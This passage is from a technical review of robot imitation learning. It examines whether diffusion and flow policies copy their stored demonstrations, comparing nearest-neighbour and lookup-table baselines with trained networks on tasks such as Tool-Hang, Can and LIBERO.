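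### How close a new demonstration would come

The similarity score has no baseline for how close a new human demonstration would be to the stored ones. If people always grasp a cup in much the same way, a policy could produce a new action that is still very close to a stored one. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, provide this baseline for a simulated threading task. They divided 1,000 demonstrations into two training sets of 200 each and a held-out set of 600, then trained one diffusion policy on each training set.

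One measurement is the distance from a policy's actions to the nearest actions in its own training set, divided by the same distance for held-out expert actions. This ratio would be 0 if the policy copied its training actions exactly, and about 1 if its actions were as far from the training set as the expert's. The ratio fell during training for both policies, so each became increasingly biased towards its own demonstrations.

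Sun and colleagues also gave both policies the same held-out observations and the same starting noise. Two lookup tables with different contents would usually return different actions, whereas two policies that had learned the expert's general behaviour would agree. The policies' actions became more alike early in training and then grew apart again, as the policies first learned something general and later fitted their particular demonstrations more closely. This later change is a move towards copying, though it falls short of exact replay. Sun and colleagues describe the account of He and colleagues as static because it treats copying as a property of the finished policy.

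The later policies also got worse at removing small amounts of noise from held-out actions, while improving on the training data. The relative increase in loss was largest for observations with few similar training examples. The theory of the exact score predicts this pattern, because low noise and sparse data both leave few stored actions to average over. The pull towards individual demonstrations should therefore be strongest near the edge of the data.

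### A test that rules out accidental matches

Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed an artificial task in which a policy's action almost never closely matches a training action by chance (*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*). Each observation and each action consists of 16 numbers. One number in the observation determines which values are valid for the first number in the action, and these values lie in four separate intervals. The other 15 numbers in the action are random and irrelevant to the task. A policy that has learned only the rule would be very unlikely to reproduce those 15 numbers, so an output that matches a training action on all 16 is almost certainly a copy.

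An output counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training action was at most 5% of the typical distance between two of the demonstrator's actions for the same observation. A looser test allowed 25%. When the policy was trained on 1,000 observations with one action each and then given those observations again, it copied at a high rate. Almost none of the demonstrator's own new actions passed either test.

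The policy copied training actions less often as new observations got farther from the nearest training observation. It still produced only one action for each observation, although the demonstrator would have used all four intervals. Far from the data, that action usually wasn't in the training set. A strict lookup table would return a stored action at any distance, so the policy wasn't behaving like one. The results fit better with the smoothness account of Pfrommer and colleagues, in which a policy reproduces every demonstration exactly but blends them at new observations.

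With 100,000 training examples and still one action per observation, copying almost disappeared, and the policy's outputs closely matched the demonstrator's full range of actions. This supports the idea that copying is specific to sparse data, at least for this task and network.

The cup-grasping policy seems to have copied more at new observations than this one did. The difference may come from the task, since an image encoder can give a cup between two training positions nearly the same representation as a cup at one of them, while new observations made of 16 independent random numbers are far from all the stored ones. The two studies also set different standards for what counts as a copy. The average score of 0.690 across the empty square is a loose match, corresponding to a deviation of 31% of the gap between neighbouring demonstrations.

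### Whether overfitting is necessary

From their early-stopping experiment, He and colleagues concluded that a diffusion policy must overfit to produce accurate movements. Sun and colleagues' results partly support this. In simulation, the average success rate often kept improving after the policies had begun to overfit. But the share of starting positions from which a policy succeeded at least once in many attempts peaked earlier and then fell.

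A policy's average success rate can rise while its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts falls, if success becomes concentrated on fewer starting positions. Suppose an early policy succeeds 60% of the time from position A and 20% from position B, while a later one succeeds 90% of the time from A and never from B. The average rises from 40% to 45%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, averaged over the two positions, falls from about 95% to 50%. Sun and colleagues ran the threading policy 32 times from each of 500 starting positions and observed this kind of split. Late in training, more positions had no successes and more had many.

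Copying would produce such a split, because a stored action works reliably near its own demonstration and fails repeatedly where it doesn't fit. Sun and colleagues did not test whether copying was the cause, but they did find a related change in the actions at one held-out observation. They sampled 64 actions there from an early policy and 64 from a late one. The early actions were more scattered, but the closest of them was nearer to the expert's action than any of the late ones.

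Sun and colleagues used 680 demonstrations to train a policy to push a T-shaped block with a real robot. They compared the version after 46 passes through the data with the version after 200, running each five times from each of 20 starting positions. The earlier version was 10% better on average success and 20% better on the share of positions with at least one success.

*PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced overfitting by changing the training loss instead. The method gives most of the network's weights a mean and a spread each, and adds a penalty to the loss for moving these far from their starting values. In a simulated block-pushing task with 140 training demonstrations, both a standard diffusion policy and a version with variable weights but no penalty overfitted as training went on. The penalty improved noise prediction on held-out data and raised success rates across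 several simulated tasks. The gains were largest on complex tasks and with little data, which is where He and colleagues consider overfitting most useful.

These findings don't refute the copying account, since Yeganegi and colleagues did not measure how closely the policies' actions matched the demonstrations. They do weaken the claim that overfitting is necessary. The policy that He and colleagues stopped early still made large errors on its own training data, so it failed because it was underfitted. A diffusion policy evidently has to fit its demonstrations well, but it can still benefit from some limit on how closely it fits them.

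## Experiments replacing the network with stored actions

A policy's actions can be close to those in its demonstrations even if copying the demonstrations wouldn't be enough to do the task. To test this, researchers replace the part of the policy that predicts actions with a store of demonstrated actions and count how often the robot still succeeds. The replacement may copy one stored action or average several. If the robot succeeds as often as it did with the network, stored actions are enough for that task and the network need not be doing more. The network could still work differently, for example by computing the actions without storing them.

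When the table performs worse than the network, the result is harder to interpret. The network may add something that stored actions can't provide, or the table may contain a suitable action that the lookup fails to retrieve because its distance measure is poor. The only way to tell is to build better tables and see how much of the performance gap they close.

### Averaging neighbours in a learned embedding

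The best-known early test of this kind is VINN (Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbors), a door-opening policy from Pari and colleagues in 2021. It uses a network to process images but not to choose actions. The network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same demonstration frame, for example with different crops or colours. VINN then stores the embeddings of all the frames. To choose an action, it averages the actions of the frames whose embeddings are nearest to that of the current image, with weights that fall exponentially with distance.

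Pari and colleagues compared this policy with a small network trained by behaviour cloning on the same embedding, so the two differed only in how they turned an embedding into an action. They also trained another network end to end, from image to action. Each policy had 30 attempts on three cabinets that appeared in the demonstrations.

| Policy | Handle grasped | Door opened |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from image to action | 0% | 0% |
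| Small network on the learned embedding | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Neighbour average on the learned embedding | 80% | 80% |

They then covered parts of one cabinet and gave each policy ten attempts per condition. With nothing covered, the small network opened the door nine times and VINN eight times. With the signs and the handle covered, the network succeeded once and VINN seven times. With a storage bin covered as well, the network never succeeded and VINN succeeded five times. With both bins covered, neither policy succeeded. VINN's advantage was therefore largest on unfamiliar images, although one might have expected the network to generalise better to them. Pari and colleagues suggest that the stored movements tend to bring the hand back on course after an error.

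VINN was designed for small datasets. On recorded pushing and stacking demonstrations, its predictions were about as good as the full network's or better when data were scarce, but the full network caught up as the number of demonstrations grew into the hundreds.

*Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) compared a new transformer policy with two nearest-neighbour baselines, one that copied the nearest stored action and one that averaged nearby ones. The results varied greatly between tasks. In a driving simulator, copying succeeded in 99% of runs, averaging in 100% and the transformer in 98%. In a simulated kitchen, the transformer completed at least four chores in 44% of runs, compared with 17% for copying and 21% for averaging. When a robot had to push two randomly placed blocks onto two targets, the transformer succeeded in 71% of runs and neither baseline ever succeeded.

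The table and an ordinary regression network both failed completely at pushing the blocks, while the transformer did far better. The transformer also received several past observations, which could help it stay with the block it had chosen first. A fair replacement test needs to give the table and the network the same information.

### The Action Lookup Table

He and colleagues built the Action Lookup Table to do explicitly what they believe a diffusion policy does implicitly. Each frame of a demonstration contains one image from the wrist camera, one from the fixed camera, and the hand's position and orientation. A network pretrained on ImageNet encodes the images, and further layers merge them with the hand's position into a single unit-length embedding.

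The encoder's training is contrastive, which means that it pulls matching pairs together and pushes everything else apart. Each frame yields two altered versions with embeddings z and z′, and the loss for z is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ) ].

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, τ is set to 0.4, and the sum runs over z′ and all the other altered frames in the batch. If a frame has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to the only other frame, the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the similarity to the other frame to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.13.

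After training, the encoder embeds every demonstration frame. The table stores each embedding with its demonstration number and the frame's position in that demonstration. When the robot runs, the encoder embeds the current observation, the policy looks up the most similar embedding in the table, and the robot continues the demonstration it came from, starting at the matching frame. If the best match is poor, the policy can raise a warning instead.

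The loss never uses the actions and pushes any two frames apart, even if they call for the same movement. This suits finding a single entry to copy, but gives little reason to expect that averaging neighbours in this embedding would work well.

With the cup at its training positions, the table and the diffusion policy both succeeded in 100% of runs, compared with 63.3% for the search by pixel distance. The table took about 0.009 seconds to choose an action, compared with about 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy. The table's model occupied 45.5 MB and the diffusion policy's 5.3 GB. The image encoder's parameters alone would take up about 45.5 MB, so that figure probably leaves out the stored demonstrations, which grow with the dataset.

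The pixel search took about 0.09 seconds per decision, but this delay is unlikely to be the main reason it failed, because the diffusion policy was almost 30 times slower and never failed. The search identified familiar observations perfectly, so it probably went wrong during the runs, when small errors in the robot's movements produced images that matched no stored frame exactly.

These results show that a diffusion policy need not do more than look up actions when the cup is at a training position, which is the easiest case for a lookup table. In the distractor scenes, where the cup also stayed at a training position, the pixel search matched the right demonstration in six of seven cases, one more than the diffusion policy. At its more permissive setting, the Action Lookup Table matched the right demonstration in five cases and raised a warning in the other two.

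### Closed-form diffusion policies

The Closed-Form Diffusion Policies of Mishra and Manchester, published in June 2026, need no training. They run the denoising process with the score computed directly from the stored actions, slightly smoothed. Their observations are measured positions of the hand and the objects, so they need no image encoder. Preparing the data for a block-pushing task took half a second, whereas training a neural diffusion policy on the same data took 4 hours and 20 minutes. On a laptop processor, each decision took 0.083 seconds, compared with 0.637 seconds for the neural policy.

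A real robot arm running this policy pushed a T-shaped block to its target in 18 of 25 attempts. All the demonstrations came from a simulator with different friction and with walls round the workspace. Some attempts failed because the policy directed the arm to push against a wall that the real table didn't have.

In simulation, Mishra and Manchester tested the closed-form policy and a policy that copies the single nearest entry, and compared both with published scores for neural policies. The pushing task and each of the four Robomimic tasks had 200 demonstrations. Transport is a long task for two arms, and Tool-Hang requires precise insertion. The table gives success rates, except for the pushing task, where it gives the share of the target area covered.

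| Task | Copy the nearest entry | Closed-form policy | Diffusion policy (transformer) | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 63% | 80% | 79% | 61% |
| Square | 14% | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| Transport | 1% | 59% | 84% | 47% |
| Can | 2% | 29% | 100% | 91% |
| Tool-Hang | 7% | 20% | 87% | 31% |

The closed-form policy did better than the recurrent network on three of the five tasks and about as well as the diffusion policy on pushing. On Tool-Hang it scored far below the same diffusion policy, but a convolutional diffusion policy scored only 30%. The gap between the two diffusion policies on this task was larger than the gap between the convolutional one and the closed-form policy, which uses no network.

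The two training-free policies use the same stored data and the same kind of distance, but on Square the closed-form policy succeeds 80% of the time and the other 14%. The closed-form policy draws on up to 350 nearby entries and can produce actions between the stored ones. It also starts each decision from random noise, so it may choose a different action when given the same observation again. Blending stored actions may not be the main reason for its advantage, because its performance on Square stayed acceptable when Mishra and Manchester varied the amount of action smoothing over orders of magnitude.

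### A table for forty tasks

*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) compares a table of stored actions with nine vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot follows written instructions. The table stores every second frame from 1,693 demonstrations of 40 tasks, about 137,000 entries in all. At each decision, the policy finds the 13 nearest entries, with at most one from each demonstration, and averages their action chunks. The distance to an entry adds up differences in image features, arm position, instruction, time since the start and recent observations. The image features come from a network trained only on ImageNet.

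The table succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 runs and the best model, π0.5, in 97.7%, so the table failed 3.6 times as often. Six of the nine models scored above 94%, and the other three did worse than the table. One of those three, π0, scored only 71.9%, but in *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) averaged about 92% with it on the same four groups of tasks. How many models the table beats therefore depends heavily on how well each one was fine-tuned.

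The table and π0.5 performed almost equally well on two of the four groups of tasks. The table was 9 percentage points behind on the group that tests spatial relations and 15 behind on the long tasks. A long task gives the table more chances to retrieve a wrong entry. If each half of a task succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 81% of the time.

Grachev and colleagues then changed one part of the table at a time.

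| Version of the table | Success |
|---|---|
| Full version | 91.7% |
| Copy only the nearest entry | 78.6% |
| Keep 10% of the demonstrations | 77.4% |
| Ignore the instruction | 64.6% |
| Compare small raw images instead of image features | 57.2% |

They also checked whether the models' actions resembled stored ones. For every model they compared, action chunks were typically at least as close to the training data as held-out demonstrations were, with a squared distance to the nearest training chunk 0.62 to 0.99 times as large. Retrieval would produce this result, but so would a network that had learned the demonstrators' average behaviour, because averaging removes the random variation in individual demonstrations.

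Grachev and colleagues caution that LIBERO's demonstrations densely cover the situations in the benchmark, which favours a table of stored actions. They don't take the results as evidence that nearest-neighbour policies generalise broadly.

### The dispute over Tool-Hang and Can

Pan and colleagues doubt that lookup explains how trained policies succeed at precise tasks. In a wider study of what generative policies add, they ran VINN's weighted average with five neighbours on Tool-Hang, using measured positions as observations. It succeeded in at most 12% of runs. On the same task, regression policies with three architectures averaged between 36% and 64%. Flow policies, which turn noise into an action in several steps much as diffusion policies do, averaged between 54% and 75%. Pan and colleagues accept that lookup may be enough for simpler tasks that need less precision, such as Can.

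Mishra and Manchester's results don't support that example. Copying the nearest entry succeeded in 2% of runs on Can and 7% on Tool-Hang, while the closed-form policy succeeded in 29% and 20%. Can is almost trivial for a trained network but very hard for these tables, so a table can't necessarily do a task that is easy for a network.

He and colleagues found that a diffusion policy's actions on Can were on average only 2.0 mm from the closest demonstration. If a successful policy stays that close to stored actions, the table probably doesn't fail because the data lacks suitable actions. More likely, it selects the wrong ones, or the last few millimetres matter. The two groups trained and tested separately, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

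### Spacing and precision

Mishra and Manchester suspect that their policy struggled on Can because the can's starting positions are much more spread out than those of objects in the other tasks. As a rough illustration, if 200 starting positions are scattered at random over a square 10 cm wide, a new position is on average about 0.35 cm from the nearest stored one. If the square is 30 cm wide, the average distance is about 1.1 cm. Halving this distance takes four times as many demonstrations, or eight times as many if the object's orientation varies too.

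Whether copying works depends on how this gap compares with the error the task tolerates. A gripper that can be 2 cm off will usually succeed with a gap of 1.1 cm, but an insertion that allows 2 mm of error will usually fail even with a gap of 3.5 mm. A table of stored actions can therefore succeed at a precise task if the starting positions vary little, and fail at a more tolerant task if they vary a lot. This would explain why the closed-form policy did much better on Square, which involves fitting a ring over a peg, than on Can.

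Spacing also mattered when Grachev and colleagues kept only 10% of the demonstrations. Success fell from 81.4% to 48.6% on the long tasks, but only from 97.6% to 90.2% on the group of tasks with different goals.

The gaps between demonstrations explain why the tables fail on Can, but not why the networks succeed, since the networks learned from the same 200 demonstrations. The networks must bridge those gaps either by adjusting the actions to the can's position or by choosing more suitable demonstrations.

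### Chunk length and loops

Pan and colleagues varied the length of the action chunk in their Tool-Hang test.

| Steps per chunk | Success of the five-neighbour policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 32 | 2% |

Very short chunks may fail partly because people pause just before the insertion, for varying lengths of time. If the nearest stored frames all come from such pauses, a policy that copies one step at a time keeps the robot still. The next observation is then the same as the last, so the table returns the same frames and the robot never moves again. A chunk of 16 steps is more likely to extend past the end of the pause. A chunk of 32 steps is even more likely to, but the robot then goes a long time without correcting its errors.

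Mishra and Manchester report that loops of this kind were the most common failure of their closed-form policy, especially where stored observations were sparse. Longer chunks helped because the robot ended each one in a situation less like those it had already been in. They used chunks of 24 steps on the Robomimic tasks and 12 on the pushing task. A wider bandwidth also reduced looping but made the actions less precise.

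A table of stored actions can therefore fail at a chunk length that suits the network it replaces. Chunk length only partly explains the table's poor result on Tool-Hang, because the five-neighbour policy scored far below the trained networks at every length tested.

### Which differences count as distance

When an observation consists of measured positions, the table needs a rule for comparing different quantities, such as a shift of the can and a change in the hand's height. Mishra and Manchester use the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each difference by how much that quantity varies among nearby stored observations. This makes quantities in different units comparable, but it ignores which differences matter for the task. Suppose the can's position varies by 10 cm and the hand's height by 1 cm. An entry with the can 5 cm away then has a distance of 0.5, and an entry with the hand 1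 cm higher has a distance of 1. The table ranks the first entry as closer, even if its action makes the gripper miss the can.

A wide spread of starting positions could therefore worsen a table's performance in two ways, by widening the gaps between demonstrations and by reducing the weight of the object's position in the distance metric. Mishra and Manchester did not test the second effect on the Can task, but they regard the choice of distance metric as the main obstacle for their method in general.

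Two experiments with raw images show how much a better distance can help. Grachev and colleagues reduced the camera images to 16 by 16 pixels and compared them directly. Their table failed every run in a group of ten tasks that share one scene with several small objects. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used images of 16 by 16 pixels, but fitted the distance to the actions. Its policy succeeded in 90% of runs in which a real robot arm had to pick up a bag of coffee beans, although its tasks were also easier to tell apart because each had its own set of demonstrations.

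Adang and colleagues use linear regression to predict the demonstrator's next actions from the recent images, arm positions and actions. They treat two situations as close if the regression predicts similar actions for them. A change in the pixels that is irrelevant to the action hardly affects this distance, but a small change that calls for a different movement can affect it a lot. In simulation, they used a different fitted distance and pretrained image features. Replacing that fitted distance with an ordinary one lowered the average success rate over eight tasks from 73% to 65%.

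### Weights that match the current situation

Even with a good distance measure, averaging the neighbours' actions can give the wrong answer, because the weights are not chosen to make the average of the stored situations match the current one. In the cup example, the cup is at 24 cm and the demonstrations are at 20 and 30 cm. Equal weights give a reach of 28.5 cm, which would suit a cup at 25 cm. VINN's exponential weights, with distances in centimetres, give 23.5 cm, which would suit a cup at about 21 cm. Only weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the actual position, since 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24.

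Adang and colleagues choose the weights this way in their method, Behavior Predictive Control. It retrieves a set of short stored histories, finds the weights that best reconstruct the robot's recent history, and applies the same weights to the actions that followed the stored histories. The weights may be negative, so this table can extrapolate. With no penalty on large weights, the weights for the cup at 45 cm would be −1.5 and 2.5, which gives the straight-line reach of 54.5 cm.

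Adang and colleagues prove a limit on the error of this weighted sum when the weights gᵢ add up to 1:

error ≤ ‖J(Σᵢ gᵢhᵢ − z)‖ + ½βρ² Σᵢ|gᵢ|.

Here z is the current history and the hᵢ are the retrieved ones. J describes how the expert's action changes with the history, β limits how quickly J itself changes, and ρ is the distance to the furthest retrieved history. The first term accounts for the error from failing to match the current situation, and the second for the error from treating a curved relationship as a straight line. For the cup at 24 cm, ρ is 6 cm and the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. At 45 cm, ρ is 25 cm and they add up to 4, so for the same β the second term is about 70 times as large. The method can extrapolate, but its guarantee weakens quickly past the last demonstration.

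The complete method also fits another regression to the weighted sum's errors on the demonstrations and uses it to correct the output. On the real robot, the method performed nearly as well as a fine-tuned π0.5 on two tasks and far better on a third.

| Task | Behavior Predictive Control | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Place a bag of beans on a drawer | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Open a drawer, put a sponge in it and close it | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
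| Move a bag from one plate to the other | 34 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The third result mostly reflects a difference in memory. Once the bag is in the air, a single observation doesn't show which plate it came from. π0.5 had no record of earlier observations, while the table lookup used recent history.

In simulation, with 1,000 demonstrations per task, the complete method averaged 73% success over eight tasks and π0.5 averaged 77%. Replacing the fitted weights with equal ones lowered the method's average to 63%, with the largest drop in stacking three blocks, from 62% to 30%. Removing the correction lowered the average to 42% and reduced success on a simpler stacking task from 95% to 6%.

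The stored actions were therefore not enough on their own in these tasks, even with a fitted distance and fitted weights. Much of the improvement came from a learned adjustment, though it takes minutes to fit instead of hours. The complete method still did much worse than π0.5 on two tasks, with 62% against 85% for stacking three blocks and 12% against 31% for a task with a nut.

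## Experiments isolating what the network adds

Policies that generate actions from noise do far better than tables of stored actions on precise tasks. On Tool-Hang, Pan and colleagues' five-neighbour table succeeded in at most 12% of runs. The policies' advantage could come from the network's architecture, the noise, the ability to represent several alternative actions, or the repeated steps that turn noise into an action. Pan and colleagues separated these possibilities by training the same networks in different ways.

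### Regression and flow with the same network

Studies comparing regression and generative policies have often used a more modern network for the generative policy. Pan and colleagues removed this difference on 28 benchmarks by training each network both as a flow policy and as a regression policy. They used two transformers and a convolutional network designed for generative policies, each with about 20 million parameters. The flow policy turns noise into an action in nine steps. The regression policy has the same architecture, but its noise input is always zero and it predicts the action in one pass. For LIBERO, they fine-tuned the pretrained model π0 in both ways.

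Flow was more than 5% better on only a few tasks, mainly ones that need high precision. The table gives scores for six tasks with measured positions as observations. The first two columns use the best architecture and checkpoint for each method. The last two are averages over all three architectures and the last five checkpoints.

| Task | Regression, best | Flow, best | Regression, average | Flow, average |
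|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Square | 100% | 100% | 87% | 92% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 95% | 98% | 87% | 93% |
| Kitchen | 98% | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Transport | 68% | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| Tool-Hang | 68% | 86% | 46% | 66% |

The near-ties in the middle rows depend partly on picking the best architecture, since regression was 5 or 6 points behind on average. On Tool-Hang, the choice of architecture changed regression's average by 28 points, more than the 20-point gap between the two methods.

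The type of observation did not determine which method performed better. With camera images, flow was still well ahead on Tool-Hang, but on Transport the best regression policy scored 94% and the best flow policy 84%. On six tasks with 3D point clouds, neither method was consistently ahead. On LIBERO, regression averaged 90.6% and flow 92.5% over the four groups of tasks.

### Whether alternative actions explain the gap

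The usual explanation for flow's advantage is that demonstrators act differently in the same situation, and a generative policy can choose one of their actions instead of averaging them. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

One test was to sample many actions from flow policies in situations that seemed to offer a choice. In the pushing task, the hand was on the block's symmetry axis, so going left or right was equally good. In the kitchen, the robot could start with any of several chores. On Tool-Hang, the robot was at the pause just before insertion. In each case, the samples formed a single cluster, and in the pushing task they all went to the same side.

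They then replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If the policy were choosing between a left and a right detour, averaging the samples would bring back the collision with the pillar.

| Task | Starting noise fixed at zero | Random starting noise | Mean of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 78% | 80% | 76% |

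The mean performed almost as well as a single sample. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to large pretrained policies and also found little change.

For the third test, Pan and colleagues made a set of Tool-Hang demonstrations with no alternative actions. They ran a trained flow policy with its starting noise fixed at zero, so it always gave the same action for the same observation, and kept its successful runs. Flow policies trained on these runs succeeded 72% of the time and regression policies 64%, compared with 78% and 58% when trained on the human demonstrations.

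The gap between flow and regression shrank from 20 points to 8, and with networks half the size it shrank from 29 points to 15. With the convolutional architecture, regression beat flow on the new data by 65% to 54%. Variation in the human demonstrations may account for much of the gap. But because a network produced the new demonstrations, they could also be easier to learn for other reasons.

Pan and colleagues think the policies learned no alternatives because the data are too sparse to show any. Even a grid with two points along each dimension has 2ᵈ points in d dimensions, or over a million for an observation of 20 numbers. With a few hundred demonstrations, two conflicting actions rarely occur at nearly the same observation, so a network can learn one action for each situation and switch between them as the situation changes. In 1,000 kitchen runs per policy, regression completed the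 chores in about as many different orders as flow did. Copying the nearest demonstration would also produce this variety without any randomness.

Flow policies also switched between actions no more sharply than regression policies. When the researchers slightly disturbed the robot's movement, the next action changed more with regression policies on all three tasks. On the pushing task, their sensitivity was 0.90, compared with 0.45 for flow.

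In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) likewise found few alternative actions for the same observation in standard simulation benchmarks. The conclusion may not hold for data collected to include two routes from the same position, as in Yang's obstacle task.

### A policy with two steps

A flow policy learns a distribution of actions, receives random noise during training, and refines its action over several steps, each with its own training target. Pan and colleagues built the minimal iterative policy, which keeps the noise and the refinement but doesn't learn a distribution.

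The network π(o, x, t) receives the observation o, a rough version x of the action, and a number t that indicates how close x is to a finished action. For a demonstrated action a and random noise z, training minimises the average of

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖².

The first term is ordinary regression. The second trains the network to recover the demonstrated action from a slightly noisy copy. For example, if the action is 0.5 and the noise is −1.2, the network receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.33 and should return 0.5.

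When the robot runs, there is no demonstrated action to start from, so the policy uses its own first guess:

â₀ = π(o, 0, 0), then â = π(o, 0.9â₀, 0.9).

This stage adds no noise, and the same observation always gives the same action. On the seven hardest tasks, Pan and colleagues compared this policy with versions that keep only one of the two ingredients.

| Policy | Noise in training | Supervised refinement | Learns a distribution | Success relative to flow |
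|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | No | No | 74% |
| Noise only | Yes | No | No | 74% |
| Refinement only | No | Yes | No | 73% |
| Minimal iterative policy | Yes | Yes | No | 102% |
| Flow | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Together, the two ingredients matched flow with two passes through the network instead of nine, but neither helped on its own. With the convolutional network on Tool-Hang, refining the first guess with a second pass raised success from 50% to 74% of runs, but only from 31% to 33% without noise in training. This is probably because the second pass must correct an imperfect guess, and only training with noise prepares it for imperfect inputs. Removing the first guess's training target also lowered success on Tool-Hang, from 80% to 42% across the three architectures.

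The results were less clear on the demonstrations recorded from the flow policy. In the test with smaller networks, noise alone averaged 58%, close to the minimal iterative policy's 60% and flow's 56%, while regression averaged 41%. Whether both ingredients are needed may therefore depend on the data.

### Distance from the neighbours' actions

Pan and colleagues then looked for a property of the actions that would explain the difference in success. They proposed that good policies produce actions close to the manifold of expert actions, the surface formed by the actions an expert might plausibly take. Since nobody knows this surface exactly, they approximated it with the actions stored at nearby training states.

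To test a policy, they disturb the robot during a demonstration so that it ends up in a slightly unfamiliar state, and record the action a that the policy predicts there. They find the k training states nearest to the new one and collect their actions as the columns of a matrix A. The off-manifold distance is

min over c of ‖a − Ac‖,

where c is a list of coefficients, one per neighbour. It measures how far the predicted action lies from the closest linear combination of the neighbours' actions. The coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1, so the combinations include much more than averages.

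Suppose each action is a movement in a plane, in centimetres, and the two nearest training states have the actions (2, 1) and (4, 2). Both point in the same direction, so their combinations form the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1). Suppose the correct movement in the new state is (5, 2.5), because the target is further away than in either demonstration. If a policy predicts (5, 3), the point on the line closest to its prediction is (5.2, 2.6), and the off-manifold distance is √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45 cm.

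| Predicted movement | Distance from the correct movement | Off-manifold distance |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| (4, 2), copied from a neighbour | 1.12 | 0 |
| (−2, −1), the opposite direction | 7.83 | 0 |

The copied movement is further from the correct one than (5, 3) is, but it could still be the better choice. If the hand is sliding a peg along a narrow slot, stopping short does little harm because the next action can continue the movement, while a sideways error jams the peg. Pan and colleagues conjecture that in precise tasks, errors in some directions matter much more than in others.

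The last row shows that the measure can't detect a movement along the right line in the wrong direction. The measure also depends on the number of neighbours. If one neighbour's action were (1, 3) instead, the combinations would fill the plane and every prediction would score 0. The measure is informative only when the neighbours' actions span fewer dimensions than an action has. This is easier to arrange with action chunks, since a chunk of 16 steps with 7 numbers each has 112 dimensions.

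### Which measure predicts success

On Tool-Hang, Pan and colleagues found that validation error, the error on held-out demonstrations, predicted success poorly. Each cell below gives the validation error followed by the success rate.

| Architecture | Regression | Flow, one step | Flow, nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.063, 54% | 0.053, 36% | 0.053, 58% |
| First transformer | 0.084, 18% | 0.093, 6% | 0.089, 68% |
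| Second transformer | 0.063, 20% | 0.082, 62% | 0.080, 76% |

With the second transformer, regression had the lowest error but by far the lowest success rate. Taking nine flow steps instead of one hardly changed the error with any architecture, but it raised the success rate with all of them.

The off-manifold distance comparison covers 32 disturbed states on Tool-Hang. The values below are for policies trained on the demonstrations recorded from the flow policy, and the distance here uses absolute instead of squared differences.

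| Policy | Off-manifold distance | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.082 | 0.290 |
| Noise only | 0.078 | 0.234 |
| Minimal iterative policy | 0.063 | 0.195 |
| Flow | 0.051 | 0.217 |

The off-manifold distance separates flow and the minimal iterative policy from the other two, as Pan and colleagues report. Their statement that all the policies have the same validation error doesn't fit these numbers, since regression's error is about a third higher than flow's. If validation error also uses absolute differences, flow's error is higher, at 0.356 compared with 0.336 for regression. The comparison of flow steps therefore gives stronger evidence against validation error than this one does.

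The evidence for the off-manifold distance comes from one task and a handful of policies. The policy trained with noise alone is a possible exception, because its distance was close to regression's, but smaller networks trained that way on the same kind of data did nearly as well as the minimal iterative policy. Zhou and colleagues also object that a policy that predicts the right action more accurately in unfamiliar states will usually have a low distance too, so a low distance doesn't show that the policy is drawn towards plausible actions.

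Validation error is also misleading with much larger datasets. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained flow policies on 10,000 and 30,000 simulated demonstrations from scripts that imitate human movement. The policies succeeded much more often at the end of training than when the validation loss was lowest, even though the loss had risen in between. The squared error of the generated actions tracked success better, but it levelled off while success was still rising. One of their hypotheses is that an overfitted policy follows the nearest demonstration more closely, which keeps the robot in familiar situations. They leave a direct test to future work.

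### Plausible actions and correct ones

The Tool-Hang results suggest a weaker version of the nearest-example account, in which nearby demonstrations indicate what kind of action is plausible but don't supply the correct one. Pan and colleagues roughly agree, since they reject the lookup account for precise tasks but still use the neighbours' actions in their measure.

Their five-neighbour table shows that plausible actions aren't enough for success. The table outputs a weighted average of its neighbours' actions, so its off-manifold distance would be exactly 0 if the measure used the same neighbours. It would then beat every network on this measure, yet it rarely succeeded. A low off-manifold distance may still help a policy.

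Pan and colleagues also conclude from the table's failure that linear combinations of stored actions can't produce the correct action. The test doesn't establish this, because it used only positive weights that depend on distance. In the example with the slot, the correct movement (5, 2.5) is 1.25 times the stored movement (4, 2), so it is a linear combination of stored actions but not an average. Adang and colleagues' fitted weights, which can be negative, performed considerably better than equal weights. On tasks like these, part of what a network adds could be better coefficients for much the same stored actions.

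### Explanations for the advantage

Pan and colleagues say they don't know why refinement with noise keeps actions closer to the expert's. Earlier theory shows that generative models can learn to project onto a surface that contains their training data, but a well-trained regression policy should learn this too. The researchers tried to derive the effect in a simplified version of the minimal iterative policy, which used two linear regressions in sequence and penalised large coefficients. The penalty only shrank the predictions smoothly and did not keep them on the surface.

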